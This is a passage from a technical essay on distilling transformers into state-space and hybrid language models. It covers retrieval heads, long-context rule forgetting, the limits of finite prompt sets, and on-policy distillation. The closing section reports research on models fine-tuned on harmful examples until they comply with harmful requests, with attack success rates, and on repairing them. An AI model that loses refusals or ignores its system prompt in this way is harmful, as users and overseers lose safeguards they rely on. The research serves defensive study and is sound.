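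Jelassi and colleagues extended the comparison to Mamba. They trained models of about 160 million weights from scratch to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. When they trained on strings of up to 50 letters and tested on longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately as the strings got longer. The transformers' accuracy declined more slowly, and one with a specially designed way of representing position still copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

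They also tested published Pythia transformers and Mamba models trained on the same text. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text. But when they gave the models a phone book of 70 or more names and asked for one number, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million weights, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. On reading-comprehension questions, the two designs did about equally well with short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs grew longer. None of the models in these experiments or those in *Zoology* were produced by distillation.

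### The few heads that do the retrieval

An attention layer has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) found that only a few heads in the whole model do most of the retrieval, and that they work in two steps. In a multiple-choice question, a "gather" head first condenses each option into the last token of its line. An "aggregate" head in a later layer then compares these summaries and picks the option that answers the question.

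Bick and colleagues removed the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, leaving a model that still scored 66% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Disabling a single gather or aggregate head reduced the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while scores on tests of stored knowledge hardly changed. Mamba models also gather and then aggregate, but their heads pick up neighbouring tokens as well as the right one, so they need more heads and still do the job less well. Arora, Rathi and colleagues had found different mechanisms in small models of the two architectures. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that study's very shallow models and artificial tasks.

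In one experiment, they actually changed the architecture, distilling each layer of Llama-3.1-8B separately into a Mamba-2 layer and assembling the results. The student scored 64% on the knowledge tests against the teacher's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU against 67%. They then put the teacher's original layers back one at a time. Most made little difference or did harm, but layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%, and restoring just two of its heads gave the full improvement.

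Retrieval heads seem to matter more in conversation. When researchers disabled 20 of them in a Llama transformer with 3 billion weights, its score on a set of science questions fell from 45.5% to 42.0% in the usual multiple-choice format, but from 76.8% to 50.0% when the same questions were asked in a chat. An ordinary benchmark may therefore understate how much losing these heads harms an assistant.

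*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* bases a conversion method on this finding. The method disables each of the teacher's heads in turn, measures how much accuracy falls at looking up values in a small dictionary, and keeps only the heads whose loss lowers it most. The results below are for Llama-3.2-1B, an instruction-tuned transformer.

| Attention heads kept | Dictionary lookup | Extracting facts from web pages | Knowledge tests, relative to teacher |
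|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 101.4% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 100.1% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 101.3% |
| All 512 (the teacher) | 99.3% | 78.6% | 100% |

The student without attention matched its teacher on knowledge and could barely use a dictionary. Ten heads repaired nearly all of the damage.

In Chen and colleagues' conversions of Qwen3-1.7B, a student with no attention found a planted sentence 64.1% of the time in texts of 8,000 tokens, 16.4% at 16,000, 2.0% at 32,000 and never at 64,000. At 64,000 tokens, the teacher found it 99.5% of the time, and the hybrid that kept a quarter of its attention layers found it 90.6% of the time. The attention-free student and the hybrid had nearly identical scores on commonsense tests.

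Which layers keep attention matters as much as how many do. When Chen and colleagues put all the remaining attention in the second half of the network, accuracy at 8,000 tokens was 42.5%, lower than with no attention.

### One rule, 100 and 50,000 tokens back

Suppose a shop's system prompt contains the rule "Never quote a price", and a customer asks what a kettle costs. The question might come 100 tokens after the rule, or 50,000 tokens after it if the customer has first pasted in a long catalogue.

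If a Mamba-2 layer's fading factor $\alpha$ is constant, the share of the rule left in the state after $m$ tokens is $\alpha^m$.

| Factor $\alpha$ | Left after 100 tokens | Left after 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Practically nothing |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 0.7% |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 61% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

To keep even half of the rule over the longer distance, the layer needs an average factor of about 0.999986.

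A factor of 1 prevents fading, but the catalogue's tokens then interfere with recall of the rule. Suppose a single head has 64-dimensional keys of length 1 that point in random directions. The dot product of two different keys is then typically about 1/8 in size. A query that matches the rule's key exactly reads the rule's value at full strength, plus about an eighth of every other token's value. These unwanted pieces partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. After 100 tokens it is about 1.25 times the size of the rule's value, and after 50,000 tokens about 28 times. A trained model can reduce this interference by writing unimportant tokens into the state only weakly and spreading the rule across many heads, but it still has to balance interference against fading.

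A transformer keeps the rule's keys and values intact at both distances, though it can still give them too little attention because other tokens compete for it. We would therefore expect both models to withhold the price in the short conversation, and the attention-free student to be much more likely than its teacher to quote it in the long one.

The result should be different for a rule in the weights. Suppose post-training taught the teacher to refuse to explain how to make a bomb, and the student acquired that disposition. The student applies the same weights at every token and has only just read the request, so it can refuse as easily after 50,000 tokens of catalogue as after 100, without recalling the start of the conversation. Distillation could therefore preserve the values in a teacher's weights and still produce a student that forgets its system prompt. A test would have to distinguish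 forgetting from unwillingness to obey.

Many dispositions depend on both what the student learned in training and what it remembers of the conversation. The student may have learned to be careful with children, but it cannot act on that if it has lost the message in which the user gave her age. Similarly, if a user reveals a plan to hurt someone and much later asks a question that would otherwise be harmless, the student must remember the plan to recognize that answering may be dangerous.

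But a rule may be easier to retain than a phone number. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on two versions of a lookup task. When the key came after the text, Mamba did poorly on texts longer than those it had trained on, because it had to store everything without knowing which part it would need. When the key came first, Mamba handled longer texts perfectly, because it could keep the key and ignore whatever didn't match. A short system prompt with one prominent rule resembles this easier version, because the model can identify the rule as one that will matter when it reads it. A system prompt with two hundred rules, any of which might apply to the next request, is more like the harder version.

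### Whether a few attention layers remove the problem

A student can be built with attention, and the conversions above largely support doing so for lookup. But following an instruction may work differently from lookup.

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied nine models that were trained as hybrids rather than converted into them. They let each model read a context, erased either the attention layers' record or the fixed-size state, and then asked a question.

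| Model and task | Both memories | Attention record only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, dictionary lookup | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, answering in a requested language | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, keeping to a persona | 69% | 14% | 49% |
| Falcon-H1-34B, answering in a requested language | 96% | 25% | 41% |
| Falcon-H1-34B, keeping to a persona | 80% | 33% | 18% |

With only its attention record, the larger Qwen3.5-9B had 90% accuracy at naming the language it was supposed to use, but it answered ordinary questions in that language only about 1% of the time. Most of these models relied on attention to report an instruction and on the state to follow it. The pattern was weaker in Falcon-H1-34B, and for personas it was reversed.

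Erasing a memory puts a model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, which could explain some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention record from one context with the state from another. In every case, both Qwen models took the dictionary value from the context that supplied the attention record and the language from the context that supplied the state.

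If converted hybrids behave in the same way, a hybrid in a long conversation could break its rule while still being able to quote it, because the attention layers have kept the words but the state has lost their effect. This is a conjecture, because the experiments used short contexts with the instruction directly before the question, and because a faded state still holds more than an erased one.

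Saving memory during a conversion calls for care, because it could make the model worse at following instructions. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* reports that once the retrieval heads are in place, the state can be eight times smaller with limited loss. Its benchmarks cover knowledge and retrieval, so if a model relies on its state to follow instructions, shrinking the state might weaken that ability without affecting the scores. Choosing which heads to keep by dictionary lookup could also miss heads that help the model follow a rule given much earlier in the text.

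Fine-tuning after conversion may also weaken a model's recall. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned converted hybrids of the HypeNet design on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On one of the harder versions of the planted-sentence test, with texts of 256,000 tokens, the accuracy of a model with 9 billion weights fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. They argue that because each step of a worked solution depends mainly on the steps just before it, training adjusts the query and key weights for nearby tokens and does little to preserve their ability to find distant ones.

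Copying the old query and key weights back into the attention layers raised accuracy to only 19.6%. In a smaller model with 5 billion weights, the fine-tuning did less harm and the repair worked better. Ordinary instruction tuning instead raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.4%. A hybrid has few attention layers, so damaging them can remove most of its long-range recall.

Zhou and colleagues also measured instruction following with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. After conversion, the models with 5 and 9 billion weights scored 12.0 and 14.0 out of 100. Instruction tuning raised these scores to 26.6 and 27.2. IFEval prompts are short, so forgetting over a long distance is unlikely to be the cause. The low scores are consistent with Chen and colleagues' warning that conversion on web text can weaken what post-training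 added. A converted student can therefore fail to follow instructions because it forgets them over a long distance or because conversion weakened its post-training, and adding attention layers addresses only the forgetting.

No published test appears to vary the distance between a system-prompt rule and the request it applies to in a state-space, hybrid or converted model. Running such a test on a teacher and its student together would take little compute. Without the results, a developer would do better to train the most important rules into the weights and repeat the others shortly before each request, where even a student with no attention layers has a good chance of using them.

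## Choosing the prompts, and what a finite set leaves undetermined

The dispositions a student learns through distillation depend on the prompts the developer uses. Training compares the student with the teacher only on those prompts, but a deployed assistant receives requests that no training set contains. Some of the rarest are also the most serious, such as a question about a chemical from someone who has mentioned a plan to poison a relative. A developer who trusts the teacher wants the student to act like it in these cases too, but agreement on the training prompts doesn't guarantee that.

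### What a small average difference allows

For a prompt $x$, let $D(x)$ measure how far the student's replies differ from the teacher's. It is 0 when both models give every reply the same probability, and 1 when they have no possible reply in common. (Statisticians call it the total variation distance.) Suppose its average over a distribution of prompts $P$ is small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[D(x)] \le d.$$

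An average difference of at most $d$ still allows the student to disagree completely with the teacher on any set of situations $A$ whose share of all prompts, $P(A)$, is at most $d$. A student that matches the teacher exactly outside $A$ and differs completely inside it has an average difference of $P(A)$, which is within the bound. For larger sets, the bound gives some protection, because the average difference within $A$ can be at most $d/P(A)$. But if a situation arises once in 100,000 prompts and the developer wants to guarantee a difference of at most 10% there, $d$ must be at most one in a million.

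The KL divergence has a similar weakness. Suppose the teacher refuses 99% of requests in the rare situation and the student refuses 1%. The divergence there is 4.5, which is very large, but it adds only 0.000045 to the average loss over all prompts, so a developer watching the loss would not notice it.

The developer also has only a finite sample of prompts. A random set of $n$ prompts contains at least one example of this situation with probability $1-(1-10^{-5})^n$.

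| Random prompts in the set | Expected examples | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

A situation that arises once in 100,000 prompts comes up 1,000 times a day for an assistant that receives 100 million prompts a day. There may be many such situations. If there are 1,000, they make up 1% of all requests, and a random set of 20,000 prompts will on average miss about 819 of them.

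### The case for expecting agreement elsewhere

This argument allows for every student that fits the data, including very strange ones, but training does not pick among them at random. Networks generalise to new prompts. No assistant would work otherwise, because users rarely type a prompt from the training set. A student that agrees with its teacher on a broad range of prompts will therefore probably agree with it on many others.

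Some of the best evidence for this comes from image classifiers. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared hundreds of independently trained convolutional networks and transformers on ordinary test images and on images that differed from the training data. For six of the eight kinds of difference they report in detail, how often two networks agreed on ordinary images predicted almost perfectly how often they agreed on the differing images, even when their architectures differed.

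Even when two networks' agreement on a new kind of input is predictable, it can be lower than their agreement on familiar input. Baek and colleagues fitted lines on which two networks that agree on 95% of ordinary images agree on about 88% of images with added fog and 84% of images with added snow. The relationship between the two kinds of agreement was weak for pictures of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras.

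In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained small transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (a modern recurrent design) on the same text in the same order. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the models' log-probabilities for words in context correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures.

However, simple statistics such as a word's frequency and the few words before it explained up to 98% of the variation in such predictions, so the models could agree closely by learning the same ordinary patterns. The researchers also excluded text that a classifier rated more than 10% likely to be toxic, which removes many of the cases where a difference in values would show.

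### How a new architecture changes generalisation

Generalisation depends on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others when all of them fit the data. Architecture is one source of this bias, so two architectures can learn the same answers on the training prompts but generalise differently to new prompts.

Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, tested this with a change of architecture. A convolutional network, or CNN, applies the same small filters all over an image, so it can recognise a digit that has moved. An MLP has separate weights for each position, so it has to learn what a digit looks like in each position separately. The researchers trained both on ordinary handwritten digits, distilled each into the other, and tested them on resized or moved digits.

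| Network | Ordinary digits | Resized digits | Moved digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| MLP | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| MLP distilled from a CNN | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| CNN distilled from an MLP | 99.0% | 95.5% | 97.6% |

Learning from a CNN closed about two thirds of the MLP's accuracy gap on resized digits, but less than a quarter of its gap on moved ones. Given their accuracies, the student and teacher must have agreed on at least 98% of ordinary digits, but can have agreed on at most about 53% of moved ones. When the MLP taught the CNN, the CNN still recognised moved digits almost as well as ever, although its teacher got most of them wrong, so it did not copy the teacher's behaviour on those digits.

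Abnar and colleagues also distilled between transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design that, like a state-space model, has a fixed-size memory. They tested whether each model chose the verb form that agreed with the subject when another noun came between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". With ordinary training, the transformer scored 91.9% and the LSTM 94.0%. After distillation, a transformer taught by an LSTM scored 93.0%, and an LSTM taught by a transformer scored 90.8%, slightly below its teacher.

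Distillation can therefore pass on some of a teacher's way of generalising. *OOD Generalization using Confidence Aware Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that image classifiers can pick up a bias towards texture or shape from a teacher with a different architecture. How much the student picks up seems to depend on the task.

A direct comparison of Mamba with a transformer produced a larger difference. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) taught small models facts about 1,000 invented entities and trained them to answer questions such as which of five entities had the highest value for some attribute. The models learned the facts about every entity, but the training questions covered only 90% of the entities. A transformer that wrote out the values before answering scored over 90% on questions about the remaining entities. A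 Mamba model of the same size, trained the same way, was perfect on questions about the entities in the training questions but got almost no questions about the others right.

A disposition could fail in the same way. A student might be careful with every dangerous substance in its training prompts but careless with others it knows to be dangerous. But the earlier result came from one artificial task, with small models trained from scratch, and other results show less contrast. In one of the recall tasks Arora and colleagues used, both attention and Mamba models generalised to query-answer pairs they had never seen, though Mamba relied more on memorisation. A theoretical comparison in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) even favours Mamba over linear transformers when most of the examples in a prompt contain an unfamiliar disturbance.

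A large, capable teacher and student may also have more in common than these small networks did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that published models with the same base architecture were more likely to make the same mistakes, but so were more accurate models.

*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the same uncertainty in a case where the developer distrusts the teacher and wants the student to learn its abilities without its bad tendencies. It suggests that the student might infer enough from ordinary outputs to develop a similar internal structure, and so inherit the tendencies anyway. Alternatively, the student might behave like a mixture of possible agents that all match the teacher on the training prompts but differ elsewhere. A developer who trusts the teacher has the opposite preference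 and hopes for the similar internal structure.

### How closely students match their teachers

The argument so far depends on the student matching the teacher at least on the training prompts. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* tested this mostly with image classifiers, using the same architecture for teacher and student. A small network trained to copy another on handwritten digits agreed with it on over 99% of new images. With larger networks and 100 kinds of object, agreement stayed below 80% when the teacher was a single network and reached at most 86% when the teacher averaged the predictions of five.

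Even those figures overstate how much the students copied their teachers. Students trained on a different teacher of the same kind often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own student did. Much of the agreement came from all the networks being good at the task. Similarly, a student might refuse the same requests as its teacher because most assistants refuse them.

The shortage of prompts explained only part of the mismatch between student and teacher. More varied training images helped slightly, but they made it harder for the student to match the teacher on those images, and agreement fell as low as 60% under heavy distortion. Longer training helped little. In one experiment, increasing the number of passes through the data from 300 to 5,000 raised agreement on the training images from 79% to 83%.

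Starting close to the teacher did help. When the student started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights, it still matched the teacher poorly with 25% of the teacher's weights, but reached nearly 100% agreement with 37.5%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before training made no difference. The benefit of starting near the final weights is a point in favour of conversion, although the new layers have no exact weights to copy and the experiment did not change the architecture.

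Later studies also found imperfect copies. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), student networks with the same design as their teachers did not fully agree with them at any dataset size. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distilled language models gave answers closer to their teacher's than ordinary fine-tuned models did, but that how close the answers were was only weakly related to how well the models performed. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a stricter measure of closeness, which checks whether the student ranks all the possible answers in the same order as the teacher.

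The closest evidence on values comes from Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026). In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, they report that a student can come close to its teacher in perplexity or task accuracy and still differ substantially in truthfulness and ethical judgement. They suggest that the distillation data may contain too few relevant examples, and that a small student may prioritise the most common patterns. Their students were smaller models from the same families as their teachers (GPT-2 and Qwen), so a change of architecture did not cause these differences.

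### Learning more from each prompt

A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can learn more from a prompt than the teacher's most likely reply. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several forms of the loss, which can compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's for every token in the vocabulary, for a subset of tokens, or only for the token the student sampled. The last option is the most common and requires the least computation.

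The subset form rescales each model's probabilities to sum to one within the subset, which can hide differences in how likely the models are to choose tokens outside it. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens in the subset probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, and a third token outside it 0.10. If the student gives them 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, the rescaled probabilities are identical and the loss is zero, although the student chooses the third token only a tenth as often. If that token begins a refusal, the loss doesn't measure the resulting drop in refusals.

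Matching the full distribution removes this gap, but only for the prompts in the set.

### Sampling broadly

The simplest way to choose prompts is to draw them at random from a wide range of real requests. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied this for on-policy distillation between transformers, often with a teacher that was a further-trained version of the student. They found that few prompts were enough. Four prompts from one collection of mathematics problems gave the same mathematics score as 3,840 from another. One reason is that the student writes a new reply each time, so even a single prompt gives the teacher many contexts to score.

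But the choice of prompts still mattered. One student scored 53.3 before training and between 50.0 and 61.4 after training on a single coding prompt, depending on the prompt. In another experiment, training on 48 school mathematics problems produced a mathematics score of 31.1, compared with 42.8 for 48 harder problems. The school problems also increased the KL divergence between student and teacher on a separate set of mathematics texts by 13.6%, so distillation on the wrong prompts can make a student less like its teacher on other texts.

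Wang, Lyu and colleagues suggest that a few simple prompts may be enough for broad changes in behaviour, while behaviour that depends on context needs prompts that bring it out. If that also holds for dispositions, a polite tone might transfer from almost any conversation, but a habit of becoming cautious when a user seems to be a child would need conversations in which a user seems to be a child. (Some traits can also arrive through unrelated prompts.)

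Randomly sampled prompts control the student's behaviour in common situations roughly in proportion to how often those situations occur. The sample should also include conversations as long as those the student will handle. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) found that Mamba's performance on longer inputs depended strongly on the lengths it was trained on, and that a larger state did not consistently help. Transformers generalised well to new lengths in the same image-reconstruction experiments, so short prompts that were adequate for a transformer teacher may not be enough for a state-space student.

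### Writing prompts for rare cases

The developer can write prompts for a rare, high-stakes situation instead of relying on random sampling to produce them. Adding 200 examples of a one-in-100,000 situation to a set of 20,000 prompts provides about as many as 20 million random prompts would contain. The situation then makes up about 1% of the training set, so the reversed refusals in the earlier example would add about 0.045 to the average loss, a thousand times as much as before. The bound $d/P(A)$ also becomes useful. If the average difference over the new set is 0.1%, the average difference within the situation is at most about 10%.

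That guarantee covers only the kind of prompt the developer wrote, and real users may approach the same situation in other ways. Harmful prompts alone also don't determine where the student will stop refusing. If every training prompt about locks comes from a burglar and the teacher refuses them all, a student that refuses any question about locks fits the data perfectly. So the set also needs similar but harmless requests, such as one from a person locked out of their own home.

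To repair students after distillation, Shubham and colleagues trained them on targeted pairs of desirable and undesirable answers while limiting changes to their other predictions. In the GPT-2 students, this improved scores for ethical judgement by 5% to 9% and for truthfulness by 2% to 5%, while perplexity rose by at most 1.6%. The method makes the student prefer the better answer in each pair, which may not be the answer the teacher would have given. A developer who wants a copy of the teacher should have the teacher supply the preferred answers.

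### Searching for disagreement

A developer can also run both models on a large pool of prompts and train on those where they differ most. The evidence that this improves average ability is mixed. Wang, Lyu and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing prompts from a collection of mathematics problems. Random sampling had the highest average score over four tests, 37.7 with 8 prompts and 37.6 with 48. Choosing by disagreement gave 36.9 and 37.0, and choosing hard problems gave 37.2 and 36.9. But *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that a few hard examples work well across several pairs of models, even when the teacher cannot solve them. Both results may be right, because the differences in the first study are small and its other experiments show that the best prompts depend on the pair of models.

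Neither study looked at dispositions, where the purpose of a search is to find rare failures, and fixing one probably won't raise an average score. A pool of 10 million ordinary prompts contains about 100 examples of a one-in-100,000 situation, and if the student acts differently from the teacher there, a search can rank those examples near the top. Ranking prompts by KL divergence alone would also bring up many harmless differences in wording. It would be better to sort the replies by what they do, such as refusing, complying or giving a warning, and look for prompts where the two models differ.

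The search has to continue after retraining, because training on the disagreements it found may create new ones, as the school mathematics problems did. It also cannot find failures on prompts that are not in the pool. For a state-space student, the known differences between architectures suggest adding very long conversations and prompts about familiar kinds of danger that involve names and substances absent from the distillation prompts.

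## Training on the student's own text under the teacher's supervision

A model generates each token of a reply after the first from both the prompt and the text it has already written. A student trained only on text from the teacher or a dataset gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation provides that practice by training the student on its own replies.

### One training step

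Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, sets out the procedure:

1. The student writes a reply, sampling each token from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the reply in a single pass and returns the probability it gives to each token the student chose.
3. The training program subtracts the teacher's log-probability for each token from the student's. The result is the token's penalty.
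4. An update to the student's weights makes tokens with high penalties less likely and tokens with negative penalties more likely.

If the student wrote "Sure" with a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is $\ln 30$, or 3.4. Averaged over everything the student might write at that point, the penalty equals the reverse KL, which puts the student's distribution first. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ of $H$ tokens, the loss that Raje and colleagues use is

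$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim q_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $q_\theta$ is the student with weights $\theta$, $p$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$.

### Forward and reverse KL

Which student scores better depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose a user again asks how to open a neighbour's lock, and neither of two small students can match the teacher exactly.

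| First token | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| "Why" | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | | 0.185 | 0.532 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.432 | 0.319 |

Forward KL favours student A, which agrees to help 20 times as often as the teacher. Reverse KL favours student B, which agrees as rarely as the teacher but has almost stopped asking why the user wants to know. Reverse KL is therefore better at preventing new bad behaviour, while forward KL is better at preserving behaviour that the teacher shows only some of the time.

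A student also relearns a lost behaviour slowly under reverse KL. Suppose the teacher refuses a request 90% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time, and a single token determines whether each refuses or complies. The slope of the forward KL with respect to the refusal token's raw score is −0.899, while that of the reverse KL is −0.009, about a hundredth as large. If the developer scores only tokens the student samples, about one reply in a thousand will contain a refusal. Thinking Machines Lab notes that ordinary fine-tuning can introduce new tokens, while reverse KL selects among those the student already produces. A converted student that has stopped refusing should probably train on refusals written by the teacher before it trains on its own text.

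### How small errors add up

Suppose that at 1% of positions, a student trained off-policy picks a token the teacher would not have picked. The probability that a 200-token answer contains no such token is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, so about 87% of answers contain at least one. Many of these tokens are harmless. But after one appears, the student is continuing text unlike its training text, so it may make more errors, which make the text even less like its training text. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* calls this problem exposure bias.

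Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived limits on the damage for imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. In terms of language models, let each token have a cost between 0 and 1, let $T$ be the length of the answer, and let $\epsilon$ be the student's error rate on text the teacher wrote. The student's expected total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most

$$T^2\epsilon.$$

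The square arises because any of the $T$ tokens can be the first error, and that error can spoil up to $T$ tokens. If the student trains in the contexts that it reaches itself, and $\epsilon$ is its error rate there, the limit becomes

$$uT\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one error can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With 200 tokens, an error rate of 0.1% and $u=5$, the quadratic limit is 40 and the linear one is 1. Doubling the length raises them to 160 and 2.

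These are worst cases, and the linear limit helps only when the student can repair its errors. It can often correct an arithmetic slip in the next line, but if it has already revealed how to make a poison, apologizing later does not undo the disclosure. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) cites one paper that argues it may not be critical and several that link it to poor text. A developer can measure it as *LLMR* (2024) does, by comparing the KL divergence between teacher and student on text the student wrote with the divergence on text the teacher wrote. If these are 0.03 and 0.02 respectively, the excess error is 50%. *LLMR* found high excess error after distillation with either direction of KL, so reverse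 KL alone may not solve the problem.

### Development, costs and scores

Agarwal's team separated the choice of text from the choice of loss. Their method, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), takes a fraction $\lambda$ of the training replies from the student and the rest from a fixed dataset, and it can use forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture of the two. They distilled T5, an older transformer, from a version with about 3 billion weights into versions with 77 to 800 million. Across these students, the gains from fully on-policy training ($\lambda = 1$) were 2.1 times those from the usual distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. The best loss depended on the task. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL for training on general instructions, the task closest to training an assistant.

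*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used reverse KL over whole replies, so the training signal for each token also depended on the tokens after it. In one test, the teacher was a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights and the student had 7 billion. GPT-4 graded answers to 500 instructions against reference answers. The student trained with this method scored 76.4, compared with 73.7 for off-policy matching of probabilities and 73.6 for training on the teacher's text. The teacher scored 79.0. The whole-reply loss also favoured very short answers, even empty ones, until the researchers corrected for length.

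Thinking Machines Lab's version is simpler because it scores each token only on its own penalty. The company built on a result from the Qwen3 team, which had compared two ways of continuing training after off-policy distillation. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | Graphics-processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
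| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation takes little computation, partly because the teacher only processes existing text, which is faster than generating it, and partly because every token receives a score, whereas reinforcement learning on final answers gives one score per reply. Thinking Machines Lab used it to raise the AIME 2024 score of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The lab estimated that reaching the same score by continuing off-policy training would have taken about two million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation.

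The company's most relevant experiment for preserving values restored behaviour that later training had damaged. Qwen3-8B scored 85% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. Fine-tuning on company documents alone reduced this to 45%, while mixing in 30% chat data reduced it only to 79%. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts. The IFEval score rose to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. Training on text from a trusted model was not enough, since Qwen3-32B's IFEval score fell when it was fine-tuned on samples of its own replies. This may be because each small batch differs slightly from the model's full distribution, and these differences accumulate as the weights change.

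A habit can pass to the student in the same way. LMSYS (2026) reports that a Qwen3.5 student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning without a reward for correct answers and without losing performance. None of the experiments so far changed the architecture.

### Use across a change of architecture

Raje and colleagues successfully used on-policy distillation to convert models to a different architecture. In the last stage, the hybrid student first wrote replies of 512 tokens. They doubled the length whenever the KL divergence stopped falling, up to about 32,000 tokens. The gradual increase suits a fixed-size memory, because the early replies were too short for many errors to accumulate in it.

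They also trained versions of the Qwen3-4B student on text it had not written. These are the scores after 400 million tokens of this last stage.

| Source of the replies | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 87.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Teacher | 80.0% | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| Dataset | 78.1% | 17.1% | 15.8% |

The teacher's own solutions were hardly better than the dataset's, so poor text was not the main problem with off-policy training. But the off-policy versions appear to have used forward KL, so the difference may come partly from the loss.

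Most of these hybrids used Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention. The procedure also worked with Mamba-3, a kind of state-space layer. After a billion on-policy tokens, the Mamba-3 version of Qwen3-4B scored 91.0%, 50.0% and 35.0% on the three tests. Recovery was uneven, and the Gated DeltaNet students kept only 87% and 94% of their teachers' scores on commonsense tests, possibly because the on-policy prompts focused on mathematics, retrieval and general instructions. The experiments measured abilities and did not test refusals or other values.

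Raje's team also cites NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as evidence that the method works on large hybrids. Nemotron's post-training included on-policy distillation from several teachers.

### Teachers for safety

The experiments on safety stay within one model family. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies how to repair a model that was fine-tuned on a useful task mixed with 1,500 harmful examples, and that learned to comply with harmful requests as well as to do the task. The repair uses two frozen teachers. The original, safe model supervises the student on harmful prompts, and the compromised model supervises it on the task to preserve that skill. The source of each example determines which teacher is used.

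The loss covers the teacher's 50 most likely tokens and groups all the others into one remainder. Including the remainder would raise the loss from zero to 0.144 in the earlier example of a rescaled subset.

Here are the results when the task was writing SQL database queries and all prompts used each model's normal chat format. The percentages are attack success rates on 700 harmful prompts.

| Model | Original | Compromised | Repaired | SQL score before and after repair |
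|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7% | 62.1% | 2.4% | 0.611, 0.626 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 61.6% | 7.9% | 0.696, 0.696 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4% | 63.3% | 5.3% | 0.693, 0.689 |

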